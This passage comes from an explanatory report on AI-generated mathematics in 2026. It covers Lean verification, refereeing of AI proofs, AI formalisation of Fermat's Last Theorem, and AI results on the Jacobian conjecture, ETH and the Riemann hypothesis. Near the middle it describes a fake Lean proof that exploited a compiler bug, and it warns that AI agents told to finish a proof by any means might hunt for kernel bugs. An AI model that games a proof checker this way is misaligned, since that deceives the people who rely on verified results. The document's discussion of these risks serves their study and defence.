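If the proof had offered n + 1 for k, the two sides would have differed and the kernel would have rejected it.

Users don't write the term for a long proof by hand. They give commands called tactics, which might simplify an equation or start a proof by induction, and the tactics build the term. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that a faulty tactic cannot get a false proof accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. For the same reason, nobody has to trust an AI that writes Lean code.

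Most proofs in Lean also rely on up to three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and one concerns grouping related objects together. Users can add other axioms, and a careless or dishonest author could add the theorem itself as an axiom. An author can also write `sorry` instead of a proof, and Lean will accept the step with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any added axioms and any use of `sorry`. The list is empty for `double_even`.

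A person still has to read the definition and the statement. Suppose the author had left out the final "+ k", so that a number counted as even whenever it equalled some k. Every number, including 7, would then count as even, and the kernel would accept the theorem with the proof `⟨n + n, rfl⟩`. Anyone who trusted the name `IsEven` would misunderstand what Lean had verified. Definitions from Mathlib carry less risk, because experts have already read them.

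### The labour of refereeing for First Proof

Mathematicians do not normally write proofs in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, doubts that anyone has ever submitted an article written this way. Referees therefore have to decide whether each gap in a proof is harmless. First Proof shows roughly how long this takes for AI-written answers.

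In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted the first batch of *First Proof*, ten questions from their own unpublished research, and kept the answers encrypted while others tried to solve them. There were no official referees. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's model seemed to have solved five and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Some wrong answers had a mistake deep in a tedious calculation, and others cited a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found a few answers almost impossible to check.

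*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 expert referees met at Harvard for two days in June to grade 39 answers of up to 12 pages each. Two or three referees read each answer without knowing which system had written it, and graded it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An answer with a mathematical error needed only minor revisions if the referees would trust another expert to fix the error without seeing the correction themselves.

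If all 30 referees worked for both days, they spent 60 working days in total, or about a day and a half per answer. The answers often gave too little detail on the hardest steps, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. Moskowitz reports that even some correct proofs were so clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

The referees also caught uncredited copying, which Lean would have missed because it checks only whether a proof is valid. Richard Schwartz had contributed a problem about Möbius bands that resembled a theorem he had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and several answers reused his terminology and even his labels without citing him.

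On the other hand, a kernel always gives the same verdict on the same proof, whereas referees often disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the reports to build a test for automatic proof checkers. The researchers first dropped one system whose answers had many errors, which left 29 or 30 answers. They then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed, of which 13 were flawed and three were correct. Some of the disagreements may have been about how serious an error was rather than whether there was one.

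By the third batch, in October, the answers were better and cheaper, but refereeing them was no faster. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36, whereas the company's previous entry had solved five for $117. The organisers again needed 30 reviewers for two days. They also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so that systems would have a reason to leave a problem blank. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system left five of the ten problems blank, which presumably gave the reviewers less to read. Only three of its five answers counted as correct.

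### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with a grant of £1 million over five years. The project follows a modern proof, and people review every addition. The goal for 2029 is a partial formal proof that takes for granted some deep results from the 1980s or earlier. The team is also writing the general parts so that they can go into Mathlib.

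Anthropic started a team of AI agents on the same theorem on 7 August 2026, and they finished on 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and otherwise offered encouragement or suggested what to do next. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded after moving to the Prove2Me platform, which tracks which statements depend on which others. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the run would have cost about $300,000 at the public price of a similar model, much less than Buzzard's grant.

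The agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and they made mistakes that human referees also make. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but the kernel would not have accepted a proof of it.

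The proof still needed further checks after the platform marked the theorem as proved. Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes that the statements the proof relies on are true, so two theorems could each rely on the other and both pass. Anthropic's team recompiled everything the next morning and built it as a single project the day after. The build would have failed if the final theorem had used `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three. The team then ran two outside tools. One confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement using only Mathlib's definitions and rechecked the whole proof with the kernel. The other, nanoda, is a separate version of the kernel written in another programming language, and it also accepted the proof.

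Buzzard compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating. He asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100, which he read and found to define a convenient tactic. Formal verification, including both the writing and the checks, took about two weeks, whereas Wiles and his referees needed almost two years to go from the first announcement to a published proof.

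This comparison unfairly favours the AI agents, because Wiles had to repair a new argument, while they followed a 1995 account of one that experts already trusted. Buzzard puts the chance that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9% and thinks the formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics. But he was impressed that AI had formalised thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, which suggests that it could soon do the same for new research as it appears. He also told Anthropic that people currently check mathematics written by language models at great expense, and that automatic formalisation could reduce referees' work.

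Formalisation can also help when a new proof is wrong. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a long paper that its author submitted to a number theory journal that year. The proof had a gap, and the attempt to formalise it showed exactly where the gap was. A referee who cannot follow a step has to work out whether the author made a mistake or just left something out, and sometimes has to write and ask.

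Fast checking has started to change the order in which mathematicians work. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a readable explanation. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean check had not finished.

### What can still go wrong

People are most easily misled by a correct formal proof when they misread its statement, and experts need time to check statements. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the problems had a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Experts would have to compare about 156 statements, in many different fields.

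Fermat's Last Theorem was an easy case, because its statement involves only whole numbers and Mathlib already had a version of it. The agents also defined many complicated objects for the proof, but nobody has to read those definitions to trust the result. If one of them were wrong and the theorem still followed, the theorem would still be true.

Those definitions do matter to anyone who wants to use a result from the middle of the proof. The agents proved several famous theorems, including Kenneth Ribet's level-lowering theorem, only in the special cases they needed. Anthropic therefore warns in its documentation against citing these results as formalisations of the general theorems. Someone who found the result by searching the code for Ribet's name could easily assume that the general theorem had been proved.

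Lean itself can also have faults. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which contains a very short fake proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. If a program asked for a piece at a position enormously far beyond the end of the text, the function was supposed to return nothing. Lean's logical definition of the function returned nothing, but the compiled version, which the computer runs directly, returned the entire text.

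Trail of Bits used the logical definition to prove that the piece was empty and the compiled version to prove that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". These results contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted Fermat's Last Theorem and would also have accepted its negation.

The kernel had worked correctly. To use a compiled program in a proof, an author has to call `native_decide`, which runs the program and adds its answer as an axiom. The fake proof therefore listed four axioms instead of three, and the bug could fool only someone who looked at Lean's check mark and not at the list. Anthropic's build would have rejected the proof. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed part of it about three hours after the report and had made the two versions of the function agree within five days.

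A bug in the kernel would be more serious, because `#print axioms` might not reveal it. The Next Web notes that people have recently found bugs in Lean that could let a false proof through, and that AI agents told to finish a proof by any means might look for more. This risk made Anthropic's use of nanoda worthwhile, and it is why several independent checkers also examined the Riemann proof.

Finally, a formal proof can differ from the paper that comes with it, since the kernel checks only the code. One step in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses the work of Barry Mazur. After a comment from a human reviewer, one of Anthropic's agents checked which of Mazur's arguments the finished code used. The agent believed that people usually cite his 1978 argument for this step, but the code followed one from 1977.

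If somebody had written up the proof with the usual citation, the paper would have described an argument that Lean never checked. The theorem would still be true, but readers could spend weeks on the wrong argument, or find a gap in the paper and wrongly doubt the theorem. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) sensibly instructs an AI grader to grade the written proof and the code separately, and not to give the top grade to code that verifies only part of the proof. Someone who can follow both the proof and the code still has to compare them.

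### Why correct code may be hard to reuse

Mathlib's editors would not accept Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in its present form, although nobody doubts that it is correct. They want each theorem in its general form, proved once, in files of reasonable length and with explanations for readers. Rothgang explains in *Growing mathlib* that the editors keep everything in one library because any two parts of mathematics might be useful together.

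Anthropic asked its model Claude to compare the proof with Buzzard's project, and Claude was quite critical. The published code has no comments, and many of its lemmas have names that are meaningless to people. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files are exact copies of another, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The code is also fragile. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs.

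Smaller projects can also be too long for a library. An AI-written formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's work on packing balls in higher dimensions is about 200,000 lines long, a tenth of the size of Mathlib, but covers only a small group of theorems. Buzzard (2026) predicted this problem in a February discussion called *sloplib*. He guessed that AI tools could already write Lean code for parts of the theory of elliptic curves that he needed, but that the proofs would be about ten times too long. He thought most of Mathlib's maintainers were "kind of horrified" by the idea of letting AI write the library, and asked what exactly was wrong with it.

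*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's formal projects with Mathlib by calculating how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and then reused. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of the possible reduction in length, while OpenAI's achieved only 31%. Automated tactics account for part of the difference, but among proofs that did not use them, the figures were still 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI.

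Aryal also removed the intermediate claims from each proof. This made 40% of OpenAI's proofs shorter, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. People usually state an intermediate claim because it contains an idea worth remembering, and a good one can become a chunk in the reader's memory. A reader of OpenAI's proofs would waste some effort remembering claims that the proofs don't need.

Mathlib's editors could rewrite the best parts, but they have little time. According to Rothgang, the library has 53 reviewers, 26 of whom can accept contributions. It already has about 3,000 open proposals for changes. If the 53 reviewers divided Anthropic's 13 million lines among themselves and each read 1,000 lines a day, they would need about 245 working days, or about a year of full-time work. Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and contributors have to understand everything an AI has written for them.

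In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, called "merely true", to put AI-generated contributions in a library separate from Mathlib. Given the name, the main requirement would presumably be that the theorems are true. Mathematicians who needed only the statement of a theorem could take it from that library, and Mathlib's reviewers could concentrate on material that people want to read.

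AI systems may not need a tidy library as much as people do. Buzzard thinks Anthropic's proof shows that AI-written code is now robust enough to build on, because the proof's later layers rest on thousands of theorems that AI had formalised earlier. But the agents also started from Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other, so they benefited from people's carefully organised work. Claude suggested that people write the missing parts of Mathlib themselves and use the AI's files as a reference.

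Buzzard's grant still requires him to add the foundations of modern number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document in which people can explore the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He doubts that Anthropic will write the document.

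## AI results of 2026 that people understood within days or weeks

Experts could explain some of the most prominent AI results of 2026 within days of their release, and other researchers soon simplified or improved them. Four cases have fairly clear dates.

| Result | Released | Checked | Explained by people | Improved, simplified or re-proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | 20 May | By mathematicians before release; fully in Lean by 26 June | 20 May | By 20 May |
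| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | Tens of follow-up papers within a week |
| Faster matrix multiplication | 6 October | In Lean at release | By the end of November | By the end of November |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | In Lean at release | By 28 October | By 28 October |

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid with a well-chosen spacing gives more. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point deep inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid makes that distance 1. The best spacing gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős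 conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but OpenAI (2026) reported that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin had already shown that 0.014 works. The gain is tiny, since n^1.014 is ten times n only when n reaches about 10⁷¹. But any fixed δ disproves the conjecture, because the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit.

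Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems that have more symmetries and therefore more differences of length 1. It used class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for points in a plane.

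Mathematicians outside OpenAI had checked the proof before the announcement and written a companion paper to explain it. Summarised Essays' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026) lists nine authors, including Sawin, Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers. The mathematicians needed more time than the table suggests, because they started before the public release. Four days after the release, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) explained the problem and its history to a wider audience.

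Computers took longer to verify the whole argument than experts took to explain it. Buzzard recounts in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that a company called Logical Intelligence had formalised the AI's paper by 26 May, but its version assumed a number theory theorem whose proof takes more than 100 pages. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formal proof without that assumption. In three weeks, a new OpenAI model, Sol, had written 1.2 million lines of Lean, about half the length of Mathlib.

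People could understand the disproof without reading all 1.2 million lines of Lean code. Much of the code proves class field theory, which number theorists have known since the early twentieth century and can treat as a single unit. The code had to include those proofs because Lean's Mathlib library didn't have them yet.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns when a calculation can be run backwards. Squaring can't be run backwards, because 2 and −2 both give 4. The derivative of x² is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, where the curve turns around. If a polynomial in one variable has a constant, nonzero derivative, the polynomial's graph is a sloping straight line, so each output comes from exactly one input.

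With several variables, the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the derivative. It measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volume near a point, and if it isn't zero there, the map can be undone close to that point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the outputs are polynomials and the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone. Tao's post on his blog What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, starts from this contrast between local and global invertibility.

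On the night of 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted on X that "the jacobian conjecture is false" and credited Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, which gives the counterexample in full. It was only 216 characters long, according to a report reprinted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87-year-old mathematical conjecture*. With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, it turns three numbers x, y and z into three outputs:

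a = u³z + u(3u + 1)y²

b = y + 3xu²z + 3x(3u + 1)y²

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 2, −16) and (−1, 2, 8) both give the output (0, 2, 0), so nobody can recover the input from the output. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, u is −1, so a = −8 + 8 = 0, b = 2 − 24 + 24 = 2 and c = −2 − 6 + 8 = 0. The determinant must also be the same everywhere, and it is always −2. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the example with a few lines of computer algebra.

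So far this resembles the list of sixteen divisions by 37, which proved a fact without explaining it. But the counterexample also has an explanation. Let s = x/u. Substituting the formulas for a, b and c shows that s always satisfies

2as³ − bs² + 2s − c = 0.

To run the map backwards from known values of a, b and c, one can solve this equation for s and then work out x, y and z. A cubic equation usually has three solutions, if complex numbers count, so most outputs come from three different inputs. For the output (0, 2, 0) the equation shrinks to 2s − 2s² = 0. Its solutions, 0 and 1, lead back to the two inputs above. (A third input, (1, −1, 5), gives the same output, but there u is zero and s is undefined.)

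The map can still be undone locally because a small change in a, b and c moves each solution of the cubic only slightly, except where two solutions merge. No input corresponds to a merged solution. 1/u is half the derivative of the cubic, which is zero at a merged solution, so u would have to be infinite there.

The same idea explains why the determinant is constant. Going from x, y and z to a, b and s multiplies volume by −u, where the minus sign means a reflection. Replacing s with c multiplies volume by a further 2/u. The product is −2 wherever u isn't zero, and by continuity everywhere else too. Someone who follows this can see why the example works and could look for others based on equations of higher degree.

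Computers verified the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture within a day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle on 20 July, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others published Lean versions the same day. Tao's blog post digesting the counterexample followed on 21 July, according to a list of posts on TagTeam. Tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, but Weinreich (2026) notes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that AI sped up the writing of many of them. The number of papers therefore doesn't show how many people understood the counterexample.

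Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, has a similar objection to Tao's post. Tao disclosed that he was reporting explanations he had obtained from an AI, and Weinreich fears a future in which mathematicians only carry messages between machines. Tao's readers don't need an AI to follow the explanation, which weakens this objection. They can check the cubic equation by hand and use it without further help, which is the test Heidari and Mohseni propose for genuine understanding.

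Another counterexample that month shows that someone can verify a short result before understanding it. In a group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. Some sixty years earlier, Alexander Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for more general objects called group schemes. On 11 July a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page document with a counterexample that Sol had found. Buzzard refused to read it until somebody formalised it, which Fable did within four hours. He then read the formal statement and checked the 1,076-line file on his laptop in less than five minutes.

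### Faster matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers with n rows and n columns) by the usual method takes about n³ steps, and decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. On 6 October, OpenAI released a method that takes about n^(2.25 + ε) steps for any ε > 0, together with a Lean proof. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reported the result the next day. Doubling n multiplies the work by 8 with the usual method, by about 5.2 with an exponent of 2.37, and by about 4.8 with the new method.

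In November, Andreas Maier wrote in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers had proved OpenAI's result again. They did so within eight weeks, even though OpenAI had released the method alongside hundreds of other manuscripts. A new proof is better evidence of understanding than a reader's approval, as long as the researchers didn't leave the work to an AI.

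### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where a typical condition is "x or y or not z". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. If they are right, better algorithms could reduce the exponent, but not below cn.

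On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of at most a constant times n log log n / √(log n). This bound grows more slowly than cn for every constant c > 0, so ETH is false. OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Anthropic then released its own refutation of ETH.

Two days later, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) already recommended an easier version of the proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof meant to be simple rather than to give the fastest possible algorithm. Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the result also gives a slightly faster way to simulate machines that can guess. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post, had not verified the original proof but considered the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) "toast". OpenAI planned to work with Impagliazzo, Paturi and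 Ryan Williams to verify and study the original proof.

O'Donnell and Kintali probably understood the argument better than someone who had only checked it. Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that as a student he spent many hours on an early version of Johan Håstad's switching lemma. He checked every step but couldn't give his adviser the intuition when asked. He says he only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

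The explanations kept improving. By 22 November, Siggy (2026) had outlined the argument for readers of a general blog in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Siggy has a doctorate in physics, so the explanation had reached people outside the field in less than four weeks. Later that month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. They say that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore constructions, but that the main ideas are their own (quoted in Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

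Others worked out how large a problem has to be before the new algorithms are useful. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables, rewrites parts of the network as sums of simpler ones, merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each round lowers the exponent by a constant factor but squares the number of tables needed. As a result, for counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, the algorithm's proved bound beats the best older methods only once there are about 2^33,858 conditions.

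*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) reduced this to about 2^420 four days after the release. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the paper also proves that a broad class of similar algorithms can't become practical for general 3-SAT. Claude models searched for and developed the proofs, while Majdoddin chose the questions and decided which statements to make. The four days therefore show how fast a person and an AI can improve a result together, and may be little evidence of how fast a person could do it alone.

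### Results that had assumed the hypothesis

Computer scientists needed longer to revise the work that relied on ETH. They had used it in hundreds or thousands of papers to prove lower bounds, which are limits on how fast any algorithm can solve a given problem. Fortnow points out that these bounds may still be true, though the reason for believing them is gone. The new algorithm doesn't provide a faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

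Within a day, on 27 October, Pasin Manurangsi posted one replacement, a weaker hypothesis that others call Weak ETH. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1 − ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't come close to refuting it. If n is 2^10,000, they reduce the exponent to roughly 13% of n, ignoring a constant factor, whereas refuting Weak ETH with ε = 0.01 would require reducing the exponent to n/2^100.

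In November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proved that Weak ETH is equivalent to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. The paper also showed how to repair many old bounds at once. For example, suppose a 3-SAT formula of size s can be turned into a flat network with s² points, so that solving the formula amounts to finding a tour that visits each point once. An algorithm that found such tours in 2^(n^0.49) steps, where n is the number of points, would solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, because (s²)^0.49 = s^0.98. Weak ETH rules that out. Under ETH, the lower bound would have been slightly stronger, with an exponent of about √n.

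Erik Demaine had a personal reason to work on this, because he had recently published a book on such bounds with Bill Gasarch and Mohammad Hajiaghayi. Fortnow called the book "badly timed".

The general repair loses the difference between k and k log k in an exponent, which researchers had relied on in bounds they proved using ETH. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), which concerns the shortest network connecting a set of points, notes that many questions about whether known algorithms are optimal are open again. Computer scientists also disagree about whether Weak ETH is a reasonable assumption. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses a different assumption, which implies that no fast general method exists for finding k points in a network that are all connected to each other.

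Some people understood why ETH is false within two days, but that didn't tell them which other problems become easier as a result. Researchers have to check those problems one at a time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers this question for the problems it studies. Most of them require the solution to be connected, and the natural way to express this in 3-SAT uses about n log n variables instead of n, which cancels the gain from the new algorithm. The paper offers no better translation, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

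### Why people understood these results quickly

The Jacobian counterexample was easy to absorb partly because it is so short, but the other three results are not short. Nobody could test the ETH algorithm by running it, and the unit distance arrangements use number systems that few people outside number theory have studied. All four results construct something, whether a set of points, a map or an algorithm, and a reader can follow the construction and see what it does. Proving Erdős right, by contrast, would have required ruling out every arrangement of points that could contradict him.

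There may also have been less to learn. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts told OpenAI a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote the companion paper, asked whether the disproof had taught mathematicians anything about discrete geometry. He answered with "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory has more to offer the subject than they had thought.

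The proof's familiar tools also helped people understand it quickly. In the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem*, a mathematician who once wrote a paper with Erdős argues that the AI's advantage was that it would assume Erdős was wrong and try known methods until one worked. Jacob Tsimerman, who also co-wrote the companion paper, told Scientific American that AI systems can explore for longer "and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed". A proof found this way can be very hard to discover and still fairly easy to read, since experts already know most of what they need to follow it.

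These results also had many qualified readers with good reasons to study them. Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem, and anyone who had assumed ETH in a paper needed to know what had gone wrong. Before announcing the unit distance proof, OpenAI had asked experts to write about it. When hundreds of results appeared together on 6 October, experts could not give each one this much attention. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs yet.

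## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case so far of a result that people verified before they understood it. Volunteers confirmed the proof in about a day. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that two days after its release, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end, including the mathematician who had released it.

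### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. For a million, the estimate is about 78,627, which is about 129 more than the true count of 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get.

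In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and correspond to points in a plane. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line.

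A zero with real part σ adds an error of roughly x^σ to the estimate. If every nontrivial zero is on the line, the error can't grow much faster than √x, and when x is one million, it has to be below about 550.

AI had already proved a weaker statement. On the day of the release, Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* an AI proof that the nontrivial zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line, so their real parts are at most 7/8. This bound would allow errors of around 10¹⁴ in estimates of the number of primes up to 10¹⁶, compared with around 10⁸ if all the real parts are 1/2. Even so, a mathematician told Quanta Magazine in October that the implications of AI's partial progress were "staggering".

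### The release and the checks

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, released the proof on 20 November. He published a four-page note rather than a paper, along with 175,187 files of Lean code that contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. By 15:05 UTC, the mathematician Kit Yates had written a first account, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), which warned that a claimed proof is not yet an accepted one.

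Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the code at once and kept a public log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Times in the table are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | All the modules have compiled without errors |
| 20 November, 18:17 | Lean's kernel has accepted every module |
| 20 November, 19:06 | nanoda, an independent kernel, accepts the whole proof |
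| 20 November, 21:19 | con-leche, another independent kernel, accepts it too |
| 21 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |
| 23 November | Alpöge retracts a claim about its length |
| 25 November | A much shorter Lean proof is ready for checking |
| 1 December | Jack Thorne lectures on the proof in Cambridge |

No checker rejected any part of the proof, but some runs ended without a verdict. The checker lean4lean stopped on five modules because they contained calculations that exceeded its step limit, but it accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron could not process one kind of definition in the proof.

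The Lean and Mathlib communities judged the proof by four criteria from a Xena blog post published eight days before the release. The statement has to be right, the code has to compile, the code has to prove that statement, and the proof has to be valid. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained identical copies of the raw proof. The communities ran the checkers on one of these copies so that no malicious instructions in the original code could interfere. They also relied on con-leche and con-ron because each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound.

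Sutherland used Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model wrote the proof, but others don't have to take the results on trust. Anyone with a powerful computer can repeat the fastest check in under four minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran four checks on the university's servers and also found no errors.

Alpöge originally said that a version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long. Thomas Bloom, who helped explain the unit distance result, told reporters that the length surprised him more than the claim. On 23 November Alpöge admitted that the figure was a "joke". According to Landymore, the real length is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary. Reading 60,000 pages would still take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, at 400 words per page and the average reading speed.

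### What the computers verified

Somebody still had to check that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The first condition excludes the trivial zeros, −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are written as −2(n + 1) because Lean's natural numbers start at zero. The second condition excludes the point 1. The zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one.

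Experts had examined this statement long before the proof existed. The release also contains its own statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as 1, 5, 9, 13, much as the zeta function is used to study all primes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause and tests what would happen if each clause were missing.

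One clause restricts the theorem to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. To see why this matters, take the simplest Dirichlet L-function after the zeta function itself, which leaves out the prime 2:

L(s) = ζ(s) × (1 − 2^−s).

The extra factor is zero at 0 and at evenly spaced points directly above and below it. All these points have real part 0, not 1/2, so the statement would have been false if the clause had allowed a real part of exactly 0.

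A condition that excludes too much would be more dangerous, because the kernel could accept a proof of a statement that leaves out the hard cases. This condition is safe because number theorists have long known where the zeros outside the strip between 0 and 1 are, and the theorem covers every zero inside it.

Many mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a much larger family of functions than the release covers. In particular, the Lean theorems do not cover Dedekind zeta functions, which play a similar role for larger number systems, or automorphic L-functions. Alpöge expects to extend the method to some of these.

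### How the argument works

According to Maier, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which mathematicians use to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution, preferably many times over.

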